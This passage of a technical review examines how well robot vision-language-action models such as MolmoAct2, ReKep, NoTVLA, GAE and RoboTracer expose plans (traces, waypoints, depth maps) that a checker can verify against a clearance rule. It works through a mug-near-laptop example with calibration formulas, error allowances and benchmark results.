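Fang and colleagues argue that earlier designs that write out a plan, including MolmoAct, are too slow for real-time control because they must generate hundreds of tokens or whole predicted images before they can act. The standard version of MolmoAct2 generates no plan. A VLM with about 4 billion parameters processes the images, the instruction and the robot's state. An action expert, a separate part that produces continuous motor commands, then turns random noise into a one-second action chunk in ten steps. Each of the expert's 36 layers takes input from the matching layer of the VLM.

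On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2 per cent of runs without generating a trace, up from 86.6 per cent for MolmoAct. A developer interested only in success therefore has little reason to keep the trace. Fang and colleagues also changed the VLM, the training data and the way the model produces actions, so the improvement doesn't show that the trace was useless.

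MolmoAct2-Think, the reasoning version of MolmoAct2, restores the depth map but not the trace. It can output actions, a depth map, or a depth map followed by actions. None of these tasks trains the model on images with lines drawn on them, so users can't expect to steer it by drawing either.

MolmoAct's trace ran to the end of the task, so in the mug scene even an unreliable trace could show a checker that the arm was about to cross the keyboard. Without the trace, a checker of MolmoAct2 can't see past the first one-second chunk, and finds out only when the model has produced the chunk that takes the mug over the keyboard. Krishna's argument for readable plans doesn't apply to a depth map, which shows only the present scene.

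The checker can still use the action chunk itself. On the three types of robot that Fang and colleagues mainly focus on, the chunk contains a target for every joint, so a program can calculate where the elbow will go, which a trace can't show. The robot also carries out the whole chunk before the model processes a new image. Checking the chunk is therefore more exact than checking a trace, but it covers a much shorter part of the planned motion.

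Leaving out the trace probably saves less time than leaving out the depth map, because a trace contains at most ten numbers, while a depth map needs 100 codes. A designer who wanted to give people some warning could plausibly restore the trace without slowing the model much.

### Depth only where the image changes

MolmoAct2-Think saves time by reusing most of its depth map. It divides each new image into 100 patches and computes the cosine similarity between each patch and the same patch in the previous image. This measure equals 1 when the two sets of pixel values are proportional. If the similarity is below 0.996, the model predicts a new depth code for that patch; otherwise it keeps the old one. When only the arm moves, for example, the model reuses the codes for most of the table.

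This method has a weakness that Fang and colleagues don't discuss. It compares each image with the one just before it, rather than with the image that produced the stored code. Slow changes could keep the similarity above the threshold at every step and still add up, so the map might show a gradually shifting laptop where it used to be. A checker who relies on the map should periodically have the model predict all 100 codes again.

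In the version fine-tuned for LIBERO, a learned gate controls how much of the depth map reaches each layer of the action expert. The gate for layer ℓ is

g_ℓ = σ(w_ℓ · c_ℓ + b_ℓ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here c_ℓ is an average of the VLM's features for everything except depth, and w_ℓ and b_ℓ are learned. The gate's value lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the depth information. Fang and colleagues start b_ℓ at −4, and σ(−4) is about 0.018, so the model gets almost no depth input when fine-tuning begins. Training can increase the gate's value if depth helps, and the increase can differ between scenes.

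The weights are public, so anyone can run the model and record the gate values. If the values stay near zero, the depth map is close to being a side output. High values would show that depth information reaches the action expert, but not that the expert uses it correctly.

Fang and colleagues also replaced 10 per cent of the depth codes with random ones during fine-tuning, because the model would later have to work with its own imperfect predictions. This makes the robot more robust to a bad depth map. It also means an error in the map may not visibly affect the motion, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the map is right.

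With depth reasoning, average success on LIBERO rose from 97.2 to 98.1 per cent. The largest gain, from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent, was on the long tasks. Fang and colleagues consider the improvement real because it is largest on the hardest tasks. Over 2,000 runs, however, the average gain amounts to 38 failures instead of 56, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and they compared the best-performing checkpoint of each model.

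The gain also depended on how the depth input was trained. Without the gate, the random codes and the training to act without depth, the model reached only 97.5 per cent. These differences are small, but they suggest that the depth map helps most when the robot doesn't depend on it too heavily. Limiting that dependence is good engineering, but someone checking the depth map as a plan would want the robot to depend on it heavily.

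Even with the reused codes, reasoning about depth is slow. On an H100, a data-centre chip, the standard model generated 55.8 actions a second and the reasoning version 12.7. A chunk of ten actions therefore took about 0.18 seconds without depth and 0.79 seconds with it. If the arm keeps moving at 20 cm a second while the model computes, the mug travels nearly 4 cm in the first case and 16 cm in the second, which is more than the 10 cm margin. Fang and colleagues point out that even the faster figure, an average over whole chunks, doesn't measure how quickly the robot reacts, since the robot can't respond to anything within a chunk.

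### Traces for training and traces of the past

Some models learn to predict traces because this improves their actions, and never show the traces to anyone. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SeeTraceAct*, trained a robot to do a new task after a single video of a person doing it. The network condenses the video, the camera images and the instruction into a set of features called a visual latent plan. During training, a small decoder has to predict the gripper's future path from these features, and the network minimises a combined error:

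L_total = L_act + λ × L_trace

L_act measures the error in the actions, L_trace measures the error in the predicted path, and λ sets the weight of L_trace. To reduce L_trace, the network has to store information about the upcoming motion in the latent plan, which the action expert also receives. Son and colleagues discard the decoder after training, so the robot outputs no trace when it runs. In tests on six unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, their method succeeded in 42.8 per cent of trials on average, compared with 33.3 per cent for the best of three other methods.

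A checker could keep the decoder and display its path. The path would be a side output, but a more informative one than most, because it comes from features that the action expert also uses. The expert has other inputs too, including the images, so the path and the motion could still differ. Unlike MolmoAct, the decoder also predicts whether the gripper will be in the picture at each point, so it can flag parts of the motion that the camera won't cover.

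*LLARVA* (2024) is harder to classify. It describes the trace as an auxiliary task that helps the model locate things more precisely and so predict better actions. But the model does output the trace, from the current step to the end of the task, together with the next few actions. Son and colleagues group it with MolmoAct, as a model that uses its predicted trace to produce actions. The trace can influence the actions only if it comes before them in the output string, as it does in MolmoAct. A checker should look at some raw output to check this order before relying on the trace.

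TraceVLA, also from 2024, instead uses lines that show past motion. According to Son and colleagues, it takes them from earlier camera images and gives them to the policy as an input. Halfway through the carry, such a line would run from the mug's starting point to its present position. It would not show whether the arm will clear the laptop, though someone seeing it on a screen could easily mistake it for a plan.

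## Keypoints and waypoints carried out by a solver or fixed controller

MolmoAct can produce actions that have little to do with its own trace. Other systems prevent this by having a solver or fixed program execute the plan, so a checker can be much more confident that the robot will attempt it. But a badly placed point then sends the arm to the wrong place.

### Picking points on an image

*MOKA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V, a general-purpose VLM, to choose where a robot should move. Software draws candidate points on the objects and a grid over the picture, and GPT-4V picks from these instead of giving coordinates.

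To move the mug, GPT-4V might pick a point on the handle for the gripper to hold, a point on the mug's base, and a point on the table where the base should touch down. It also picks grid cells for the waypoints before and after contact. Software converts these choices into three-dimensional poses and moves the gripper so that the base passes through the waypoints and the target in order. Because the path describes part of the mug, it suits the laptop rule better than a path for the gripper would. The grid limits the path's precision. If five columns covered the 1.15 m view, each would be 23 cm wide, more than twice the 10 cm margin.

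In *RoboPoint*, Yuan, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM to output the points directly, using 667,000 simulated examples of pointing at objects or empty spaces. They made the empty-space examples by removing an object from a simulated scene and marking where it had stood. A depth map converts the model's points into 3D positions, and a motion planner moves the robot there. On 100 photographs of homes and offices, 46.8 per cent of the points fell inside the region the instruction described. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a motion planner cannot detect when a reachable point is the wrong one.

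### Turning points into conditions

A handful of points alone can't express a rule such as "keep the mug upright". *ReKep* (Huang, Wang et al., 2024) represents such rules as short Python functions of the points' positions.

Software first divides the image into objects, groups each object's pixels into five clusters by appearance, and puts a candidate keypoint at the centre of each cluster. It drops any candidate within 8 cm of another, so a 10 cm mug is just tall enough to have one at the rim and one at the base. A depth camera supplies the keypoints' three-dimensional positions. GPT-4o then receives the image with the keypoints numbered, divides the task into stages and writes the functions for each stage.

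Each function returns a number, and zero or less means that the condition holds. Some conditions apply only at the end of a stage, and others apply throughout it. For the second kind, the solver looks for a series of gripper poses e_1 to e_T:

minimise λ(e_1, …, e_T) subject to f(k_t) ≤ 0 for every condition f and every step t

Here k_t contains the keypoints' positions at step t, and λ is a cost that covers path length, collisions and whether the arm can reach each pose. To predict k_t, the solver assumes that points on the held object move rigidly with the gripper and that everything else stays still. The first solution takes about a second. After that, the solver updates the path about ten times a second, using the keypoints' tracked positions.

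### Two conditions for the mug

Let r and b be keypoints at the mug's rim and base, with positions in metres and z as height. The simplest way to keep the rim above the base is

f_up = b_z − r_z ≤ 0

For an upright mug 10 cm tall, f_up is −0.10. At a tilt of 45 degrees it is −0.07, so the condition still holds while coffee pours out. A stricter version limits the tilt to 10 degrees:

f_tilt = cos 10° − (r_z − b_z) / |r − b| ≤ 0

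This gives −0.015 for an upright mug and 0.278 at 45 degrees, and the second value breaks the condition. It works only if r is directly above b when the mug stands on the table, and the automatic choice of points doesn't ensure that.

For the laptop, let c = (r + b)/2 be the mug's centre and l_j the laptop's keypoints. The condition is

f_dist = 0.10 − min_j |c − l_j| ≤ 0

Suppose the nearest keypoints are at the two top corners of the screen, 30 cm apart. If the mug's centre is at the midpoint of the top edge, it is 15 cm from both corners, so the function returns −0.05 and the condition holds, although the mug has hit the screen. To protect the whole edge, the threshold would have to be roughly 30 cm to cover the 10 cm margin, the 15 cm from a corner to the midpoint, and the mug's own size. On a 60 cm carry, that would force a long detour.

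ReKep would probably not produce f_dist by default, because its standard prompt tells GPT-4o that it need not consider collisions. A user who wants the rule has to change the prompt or write the function by hand.

### What the solver enforces

ReKep handles collisions through λ instead. Twenty times a second, software uses the depth cameras to build a grid of each cell's distance to the nearest surface. It then checks up to 30 points on the gripper and the held object, and adds a penalty if any comes within 15 cm of a surface. This protects the middle of the screen's edge, which the keypoints miss. The check doesn't cover the elbow, and when checking the path, it ignores collisions within 5 cm of the start and the target.

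The conditions are also weaker in the program than in the formula. Huang and colleagues multiply each function's value by a large weight and add it to the cost, so the solver may accept a 1 cm violation of f_dist if the alternative is much longer or hard to reach. The solver also stops after a fixed amount of computation, whether or not every condition holds.

A checker should therefore evaluate the conditions again on the finished path, which takes little compute. It has to use the path the robot will follow, because the solver tests straight lines between poses about 20 cm apart, while the robot follows a smooth curve through them.

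On seven real tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded 44 per cent of the time with conditions written by GPT-4o and 69 per cent with conditions written by people. Huang and colleagues found that the software that tracks the keypoints caused the most errors. GPT-4o and the choice of keypoints also caused many, and the solver caused few. A path can therefore satisfy every condition and still be dangerous, for example if a "laptop" keypoint has drifted onto the table.

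Huang and colleagues compared ReKep in simulation with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of pouring tea, and ReKep did better only in unfamiliar scenes. With objects in familiar positions, the learned policy scored 93 per cent and ReKep scored 75. With new positions, ReKep scored 68 per cent against the policy's 31, and with new objects it scored 72 against 14.

### A curve through five waypoints

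Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NoTVLA*, a different group from ReKep's, use no solver. Their VLM marks an anchor point on the relevant object, and a depth sensor or a separate model supplies its distance from the camera. The VLM then outputs five waypoints, each with an image position (u, v), a depth d, a rotation and a gripper setting. If the matrix K describes the camera's lens, a waypoint's position relative to the camera is

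x = d K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)

Because d multiplies the whole expression, a depth that is 10 per cent too large puts the waypoint 10 per cent too far from the camera. For an object one metre away, the error is 10 cm, which is the entire margin.

Software then fits a smooth curve through the positions, turns the gripper steadily between the stated rotations, and sends targets to the arm 80 times a second. Anyone with the waypoints and the program can calculate the whole curve in advance. They need to check the whole curve because it can swing wider than the straight lines between waypoints and hit a laptop that all five waypoints avoid.

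This simple method compares well with ordinary VLAs. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, NoTVLA succeeded in 63.3 per cent of trials, compared with 57.0 for π0.5 and 46.4 for π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. In a harder version with randomised scenes, the rates fell to 28.4, 25.7 and 16.3 per cent. The systems use different VLMs, so Huang and colleagues caution against crediting the waypoints alone. Results also varied widely by task. NoTVLA scored 94 per cent at pressing a stapler, compared with 61 for π0.5, but 23 per cent at emptying a small bin into a bigger one, compared with 97 for π0.5.

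On a real robot, NoTVLA succeeded in 53 per cent of 100 trials. A policy that generates continuous actions from a related VLM succeeded in 49 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues consider their method a poor fit for tasks that depend on touch, precise force or very fast reactions.

### A frozen controller that sees only shapes

*GAE* keeps a learned controller but gives it very little information. A VLM outputs a few three-dimensional waypoints, and software joins them with a smooth curve and samples a guidance pose from it every eight steps. The controller receives the guidance, the robot's state and an uncoloured point cloud of the nearby scene, but not the instruction or the camera image, so it can't use the instruction to choose a different place for the mug. *GAE* trains the controller once on 150,000 trajectories, first to follow guidance and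 then to adjust to the point cloud, and freezes it. For new tasks, it fine-tunes only the VLM.

The controller therefore gets the destination almost entirely from the waypoints, but it has some freedom over the route. It may steer the mug around a laptop that the curve would hit, or move the mug closer to a laptop that the curve avoids. It can react only to what is in the point cloud, which software crops to the foreground before the controller receives it. A checker should make sure that the laptop is still in the cropped point cloud.

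An experiment with GAE gives some idea of how literally the controller takes its guidance. GAE's designers added random errors to the guidance poses during training, while the correct actions stayed the same. With no noise, average success was 71 per cent on short tasks, 67 on medium ones and 43 on long ones. With a noise scale of 0.1, it rose to 82, 77 and 60, and with 0.5 it fell to 68, 68 and 41. The results show that the best version had learned to treat its guidance as approximate, but they don't measure how well it copes with a bad plan, because the designers added no noise when they tested the robot. Treating guidance as approximate helps the robot finish its task, but makes the approved waypoints a less reliable indication of how it will move. However, a controller that Xie and colleagues made overly dependent on its goals succeeded in only 15 per cent of trials.

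### The same waypoints with and without a learned controller

The version of GAE published in 2026 includes a direct comparison between fixed and learned execution. In one arrangement, the learned controller carries out the VLM's waypoints. In the other, a fixed program does so by inverse kinematics, which means calculating the joint angles that put the gripper in a given pose. On real robots, the designers ran ten tasks with 20 trials each, first with objects in positions from the training data and then in new ones. Averaged over the ten tasks, the success rates in per cent were:

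| Method | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints, fixed program | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| Waypoints, GAE controller | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 55.0 | 34.0 |
| π0 | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| OpenVLA | 36.0 | 22.5 |

The fixed program did slightly better than two of the ordinary VLAs and worse than π0.5, and the learned controller beat them all. On tasks with a lot of contact, the learned controller was much better than the fixed program at carrying out waypoints. It folded a towel in 65 per cent of trials and inserted a flower in 55 per cent, against 25 and 20 per cent for the fixed program. π0.5 managed only 20 per cent on each, so a fixed program isn't necessarily worse than an ordinary VLA at such tasks.

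Depth errors also hurt the fixed program more than the learned controller. In simulation, the designers added random errors to the depth readings, which affected both the waypoints and the learned controller's point cloud.

| Size of depth noise | Fixed program | GAE controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 57% |
| 1 cm | 30% | 49% |
| 10 cm | 11% | 33% |
| 50 cm | 4% | 21% |

Huang and colleagues report the same results for NoTVLA, task by task, at 0, 1 and 10 cm. The two papers share several authors, so this is apparently one experiment and doesn't count as independent confirmation.

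Part of the learned controller's advantage comes from making up for a weak planner. When the VLM had 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the fixed program succeeded in 32 per cent of simulated trials and the learned controller in 56 per cent. After 4,000 steps, the figures were 52 and 58 per cent, so better waypoints closed most of the gap. However, the extra training lowered the VLM's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 49 to 29 per cent, which is close to guessing. The VLM may therefore no longer identify coffee as a danger to a laptop.

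### What a binding plan gives a checker

Standard motion-planning tools can check a plan that a fixed program will carry out. They calculate the joint angles along the curve, place the mug and every part of the arm in a model of the scene, and measure the smallest distance to the laptop. The checker should use the robot's own inverse-kinematics program, because an arm with seven joints can hold the mug in the same place with its elbow in different positions. With GAE's learned controller, this calculation gives only an estimate, because the final path also depends on point clouds that don't exist yet and on random starting noise.

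Even an exact distance calculation depends on the depth camera's accuracy. Suppose a calibration error makes the laptop appear 3 cm farther from the mug's route than it is. If the planner and the checker use the same camera, the planner draws a route 10 cm from where the laptop appears to be, the checker also measures 10 cm, and the mug passes 7 cm from the real laptop. A second, separately calibrated camera could reveal the error.

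Work on robots that travel through buildings shows the tradeoff between following a plan exactly and avoiding obstacles. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026) describes planners that give high scores to waypoints inside obstacles, leading the controller into a collision. It also describes controllers that, like WayTrace's, leave the planned path to avoid obstacles. Engineers can also keep the plan binding and add a safety filter that blocks dangerous commands.

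### How much replanning recovers

Supporters of fixed execution reply that the robot can correct itself by replanning. In NoTVLA, the VLM produces new waypoints every 2 to 4 seconds while the arm keeps moving, and Huang and colleagues show the robot recovering from a failed grasp this way. They also credit replanning for the robot's tolerance of small depth errors. But they leave testing the system without replanning to future work, so it's unclear how much replanning contributes. It could help little with the mug, since the carry takes 3 seconds and might finish before the first new plan arrives.

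ReKep gives a better idea of what faster updates can do. In tests on three tasks, experimenters moved objects by hand while the robot was working. Success fell from 14 of 30 trials to 8 when GPT-4o wrote the conditions, and from 23 to 14 when people wrote them. Updating the path ten times a second kept the robot working in many trials, but it didn't make up for the disturbance. Replanning also can't remove a constant error. New depth readings may average out random noise, but a badly calibrated camera will misplace every new plan in the same way.

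Replanning also adds to the checker's work, because each new path needs approval and nobody can inspect ten paths a second. ReKep's conditions usually stay the same while the paths change, however, so a person could approve f_tilt and f_dist once, before the robot starts, and have a program test every path against them.

Kratimenos and colleagues take a middle course with Cairn, which pulls π0.5 towards a planned route. On a real arm, Cairn got π0.5 round an obstacle and to a spot at the limit of the arm's reach, after π0.5 had failed at both alone. The VLA keeps its learned skill at grasping and placing, and the checker gets a route to inspect. But a VLA already tends towards certain motions, and Kratimenos and colleagues point out that a route chosen without regard to them has to be forced on it. If π0.5 tends to move the arm through the laptop, the safe route needs the strongest pull,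 so a checker has the least reason to assume that the arm will follow it.

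## Placing an image trace in three-dimensional space

A program can measure how close Cairn's planned route comes to the laptop because the route consists of positions in the room. MolmoAct's trace consists of points in a picture, so a checker has to convert each point into a position above the table before it can apply the 10 cm rule. A single picture doesn't contain enough information to do that.

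### From pixels to the robot's coordinates

The checker first has to calibrate the camera. This means finding its focal length f, which describes how strongly the lens magnifies; the image centre c, the point the camera faces directly; and the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot's base.

A point's sideways distance from the camera's axis is then

X = (u − c) Z / f

Here u is the point's horizontal position in the image, and Z is its depth, measured straight ahead from the camera. The offset from the image centre gives a direction, and the depth determines how far to go in that direction. The same formula applies to the vertical coordinate.

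Suppose the camera in the mug scene looks straight down at the table from 100 cm above it. With a 60-degree horizontal field of view, the focal length f is 0.866 image widths. A table point that appears 0.3 image widths right of the image centre is therefore 0.3 × 100 cm / 0.866 ≈ 34.6 cm to the right of the camera's axis.

Depth is easy to confuse with the straight-line distance from the lens to the point. For this point, that distance is 6 per cent longer than the depth, so confusing the two would misplace the point by about 6 cm. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had to convert straight-line distances into depths before they could score all 18 depth-estimation models in *EgoDepth-Bench* on the same scale.

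The position is still relative to the camera. Hwang and colleagues convert it to fixed coordinates in the room with

p_world = R p_camera + t

where R is a rotation that accounts for the camera's direction and t is the camera's position. If the calibration gets the direction wrong by one degree, a point a metre away moves by 1.7 cm.

Bad calibration is common, even in research data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, found wrong camera positions in many recordings from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. They projected the gripper's logged position into the image and compared its calculated depth with the depth camera's reading at that pixel. They accepted the calibration if the two depths agreed to within 5 cm in more than a third of the frames. A checker can run the same test on their own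 robot but should require closer agreement, since 5 cm is half the mug's margin. In another collection, Zhou and colleagues found recordings in which the logged camera position stayed the same while the robot's base moved, although a camera on a mobile robot needs a new position for every frame.

Once the points are in the robot's coordinates, software joins them with straight lines and adds the volume of the gripper and its load. A mug 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide fits inside a sphere of radius 6.4 cm around its centre. If the gripper holds the handle 6 cm from that centre, a sphere of radius about 12 cm around the gripping point contains the mug however the gripper turns. The line would therefore have to stay about 22 cm from the laptop to guarantee the 10 cm margin.

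### The surface behind the future gripper

The formula needs a depth for every point on the trace. Looking up a point in MolmoAct's depth map gives the depth of whatever is now behind the gripper's future position, usually the table, rather than the depth the gripper will have there. Hwang and colleagues' graffiti effect has the same cause.

The error can hide a violation. Suppose the right edge of the laptop's screen is 20 cm right of the camera's axis and the screen stands 20 cm high. The mug passes to the right of the screen, and the trace has a point 0.3 image widths right of centre. If software uses the table's depth for that point, the gripper appears to be 34.6 cm from the axis, 14.6 cm to the right of the screen. But if the gripper will be 20 cm above the table, level with the top of the screen, its depth is 80 cm and it will be 27.7 cm from the axis. The real gap is then 7.7 cm,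 and the size of the mug reduces it further.

A point in the image could correspond to any position along its line of sight, the straight line from the lens through that point. For a point 0.3 image widths off centre, a 20 cm uncertainty in depth means the position is uncertain by about 21 cm (20 cm in height and 7 cm sideways), which is twice the required clearance. The visible surface doesn't always limit this uncertainty, because the gripper may pass behind the screen.

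MolmoAct's depth map is also much coarser than its trace. Across a view 1.155 m wide, the trace has 256 horizontal steps of 4.5 mm each, while each cell of the 10 by 10 depth grid is 11.5 cm wide. Seen from above, the edge of a laptop screen takes up only a small part of one cell.

The depth map does work for the ends of a movement, where the gripper touches something, because the contact point lies on a visible surface. On a real robot arm, Zhou and colleagues take the depth from a camera where the gripper picks up or puts down an object, and use the depth their model predicts for points in mid-air. The mug rule concerns the part of the path that passes the laptop, which is in mid-air, so the depth map can't supply the depth needed to check it.

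### Supplying the missing depth

One remedy is for the model to predict a depth for each waypoint. Zhou and colleagues' model, RoboTracer, outputs 6 to 12 points, each with two image coordinates and a depth in metres. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses the same format and says one reason is that flat image coordinates can't guarantee clearance. To output room coordinates directly, both models would have had to learn the geometry of every camera. With this format, a checker can also draw the points on the image and convert them to room coordinates using a calibration they trust.

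Adding depth to a flat trace afterwards seems to work less well than predicting the two together. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to draw a flat trace and another to assign depths to it, and 31 per cent of the traces passed their test. When a single model predicted the trace and its depths together, 39 per cent passed. Replacing the second model with what they call an oracle, presumably the true depths, raised the two-step method's pass rate only to 34 per cent.

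A second camera can also be used to find the depth. If the model also draws its trace on a picture from the side, each waypoint must lie where its two lines of sight meet. The side view shows height directly, with the same 4.5 mm steps at one metre, so the grid would contribute less than a centimetre of error. The traces must also match in time, so that the third point in each picture refers to the same moment. If a waypoint's two lines of sight pass several centimetres apart, at least one trace is wrong, and the checker has a reason to reject both. A stereo camera alone can't find a waypoint's depth, because it measures only surfaces that are already there.

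A side view is useful even for a trace that includes depths. Hwang and colleagues drew predicted traces from two viewpoints and found that some looked sensible from the first but had large depth errors that were visible from the second. Someone who approves such traces on a screen should look at them from at least two directions.

The most cautious remedy is a worst-case sweep, which tests every depth the gripper could have. If the arm never lifts the mug more than 40 cm above the table, the possible positions for the point 0.3 image widths off centre form a line 42 cm long. The closest part of that line is 7.3 cm from the top of the screen, so the checker rejects the plan. Moving the point to about 0.33 image widths off centre, less than 4 cm further along the table, would keep the whole line 10 cm away. Between two waypoints, the possible positions fill a flat, wedge-shaped area, and the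 checker has to test all of it.

The sweep rejects few safe traces here only because the camera looks down, so the unknown distance is mostly height. With a camera at table level, the lines of sight would run across the table, and the sweep would reject almost any trace that crossed the laptop in the picture, even if the mug would pass half a metre in front of it. For this method, moving the camera may help more than improving the model.

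### How accurate predicted traces are

Zhou and colleagues built a test from 100 pictures of cluttered indoor scenes, each with an instruction to move an object. *RoboBrain 2.5* also used this test. The table gives the percentage of traces that started and ended in the right places and avoided collisions on the way. All the models worked from a single colour image.

| Model | Start | End | Start, end and no collision |
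|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTracer, 2 billion parameters | 73 | 55 | 39 |
| RoboBrain 2.5, first training run | 83 | 63 | 44 |
| RoboBrain 2.5, second training run | 80 | 65 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 19 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

An 8-billion-parameter version of RoboTracer scored 54 per cent on the full test. Both general-purpose models have since been replaced by newer ones. The two runs of RoboBrain 2.5 differed mainly in the make of training chip, so the gap between their scores of 44 and 36 per cent gives some idea of how much these scores vary by chance.

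The criteria are looser than the mug rule. A start point counts as correct if it is within 20 cm of the object, and an end point if it is within 20 cm of the destination. The test requires no clearance, and a trace counts as free of collisions even if up to 20 per cent of the object's points run into something, so a mug could pass partly through the laptop's screen and still succeed.

Hwang and colleagues used stricter limits to test 3D HAMSTER. In their test, RoboBrain 2.5 placed both ends of the trace within 5 cm of the recorded endpoints in 39.2 per cent of episodes and within 10 cm in 60.1 per cent, slightly behind 3D HAMSTER. The figures for Gemini 3.0 Pro were 16.2 and 29.7 per cent. The episodes came from DROID, so some of the apparent error could be due to badly calibrated recordings, if any remained.

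Measured depth seems to help. When Hwang and colleagues gave their planner a depth map as well as the colour image, the share of traces with both ends within 5 cm rose from 27.7 to 42.6 per cent. Adding measured depth and the camera's focal length raised the smaller RoboTracer's score on the full test from 39 to 45 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RoboTracer on a real robot, on a task much like the mug scene. The arm had to put a toy hamburger on the keyboard in front of a laptop without hitting anything, and it succeeded in 60 per cent of trials. In a second task, watering flowers with the can 1 to 5 cm above each one, it succeeded in 30 per cent. A fine-tuned MolmoAct succeeded in 40 per cent of the hamburger trials and 10 per cent of the watering trials. But RoboTracer was used with a motion planner that avoided collisions, and software corrected its traces before the arm followed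 them. A checker for such a system should inspect the corrected trace, since the original may cross an obstacle that the arm will avoid.

### Locating the laptop

Even with a perfect waypoint, the checker needs the laptop's position to measure the distance between them. A depth map is the right tool for locating an existing surface, but how well it works depends on whether it contains metric or relative depth.

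Metric depth is in metres. Relative depth shows which surfaces are nearer, but leaves the scale open. Depth Anything V2, which produced MolmoAct's training labels, outputs relative depth in its standard form. Its values r relate to true depth by roughly

1/Z = a r + b

with a and b unknown and different for each picture. Two known distances are enough to find them. Suppose r is 0 for a table 100 cm away and 1 for the top of a box 50 cm away. A surface with r = 0.5 is then 67 cm away, not 75 as a reader might guess from the shade of grey. MolmoAct's own maps therefore can't provide a distance in centimetres until someone supplies such reference points.

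Gao and colleagues tested depth models on pictures from head-worn cameras, taken while people did chores such as folding clothes and tidying tables. Five infrared stereo cameras provided the true depths, between 25 cm and 2 m. The best single-image metric model, UniDepth v2, had a mean error of 11.5 cm on the objects people were handling, and only 28 per cent of its object pixels were within 5 cm of the true depth. Depth Anything V2 had the same mean error on objects, even though Gao and colleagues had fitted its scale to the true depths of each picture, which no robot could do. Other metric models were off by as much as 117 cm. The wide-angle, moving cameras make this test harder than one with a fixed camera above a table.

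Gao and colleagues got much better results with more cameras. A stereo model that compared two calibrated pictures had a mean error of 2.5 cm on objects, but it gave a depth for only 81 per cent of their pixels. A checker must treat the remaining pixels as possibly occupied space. Training a six-camera model on similar scenes cut its error on objects from 33.8 to 5.2 cm, whereas correcting only the overall scale left an error of 29 cm.

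In *Pumpire*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a measurement closer to clearance, the distance between two points. They placed two markers in each of 100 indoor and outdoor scenes, measured the distance between them with a tape, and compared it with the distance calculated from each model's depth map. In the 76 ordinary scenes, the best single-image model, Metric3D v2, had a mean error of 7.3 cm, or 10.6 per cent, and UniDepth v2 had a mean error of 9.9 cm. The two models ranked in the opposite order in Gao and colleagues' test on handled objects, where Metric3D v2 was off by 20.7 cm, so a checker should measure a few known distances with their own camera before choosing a model.

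Errors in the distance between two objects partly cancel when both depths come from the same map. If the map makes everything 10 per cent too large, a 10 cm gap appears to be 11 cm. But the mug's future position comes from the planner. If the planner predicts the mug's depth correctly and the map puts the top of the screen at 88 cm instead of 80 cm, the gap between them can be wrong by 8 cm.

In the ordinary scenes, a standard depth sensor had a mean error of 2.6 cm, lower than that of any single-picture model. In the other 24 scenes, its mean error was about 4 metres, while Depth Pro, which uses only a colour picture, was off by 17 cm. Chen and colleagues chose those 24 scenes because the sensor's readings changed with the viewpoint, so the comparison is biased against the sensor, although it did fail in them.

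Depth sensors work poorly on shiny and transparent surfaces, such as a laptop's glossy screen. *AnchorD* (Dorer, Büchner and colleagues, 2026) fits a single-picture depth map to the sensor's readings patch by patch, taking the surface's shape from the picture and its scale from the sensor. *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025) describes a method for fixed cameras that aligns a depth model once and then needs only colour pictures. Both methods improve the estimate of the laptop's position, but neither can supply the gripper's depth at points it hasn't reached yet.

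### What a gripper trace leaves out

Even with perfect depths, a trace describes the path of only one point, and it isn't always obvious which one. Zhou and colleagues defined the gripper's position as a point 15 cm out from the base of the end effector when they prepared their training data from DROID. A checker who assumed the trace showed the base would misplace the gripper by 15 cm.

The trace doesn't include the wrist's rotation either, so the body of the gripper could be above the fingertips or beside them. RoboTracer leaves rotation to a motion planner, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well when orientation matters. The trace also omits the forearm and elbow. RoboTracer can instead trace the object's path, which is better for the mug rule but shows even less of the arm.

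The trace also leaves out the path between its points, which MolmoAct spaces evenly in time. An average recording by Lee and colleagues lasts about 7.5 seconds, so a full trace from the start has a point roughly every 1.9 seconds. An arm moving at 20 cm a second travels 37 cm in that time. For the shorter mug carry, the points might be 15 cm apart. If the real path between two of them is 25 per cent longer than the straight line, it can stray up to 5.6 cm from that line.

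The points are evenly spaced in time, so the arm will move faster where they are further apart. But the trace doesn't give the total time, so the same five points could describe a gentle carry or one fast enough to spill the coffee.

### Adding up the allowances

A checker can allow for these uncertainties by requiring a larger gap between the trace and the laptop. The allowances below assume that the planner predicts a depth for each waypoint and that a stereo camera locates the laptop.

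| Allowance | Centimetres |
|---|---|
| Required clearance | 10 |
| Mug at any angle in the gripper | 12 |
| Path between points | 6 |
| Waypoint position | 5 |
| Laptop position | 2.5 |
| Camera direction wrong by one degree | 1.7 |
| Rounding to the trace's grid | 0.3 |
| Total | 37.5 |

The total is pessimistic, because the errors are unlikely to all point towards the laptop. If the last five errors are independent, they combine to about 8.4 cm instead of 15.5 cm, and the total falls to about 30 cm. However, 5 cm is optimistic for current planners, which place both ends of the path that accurately in fewer than half of Hwang and colleagues' episodes. The 2.5 cm figure is an average, so the error can be larger. The table also leaves out the elbow and assumes that the arm follows the trace exactly.

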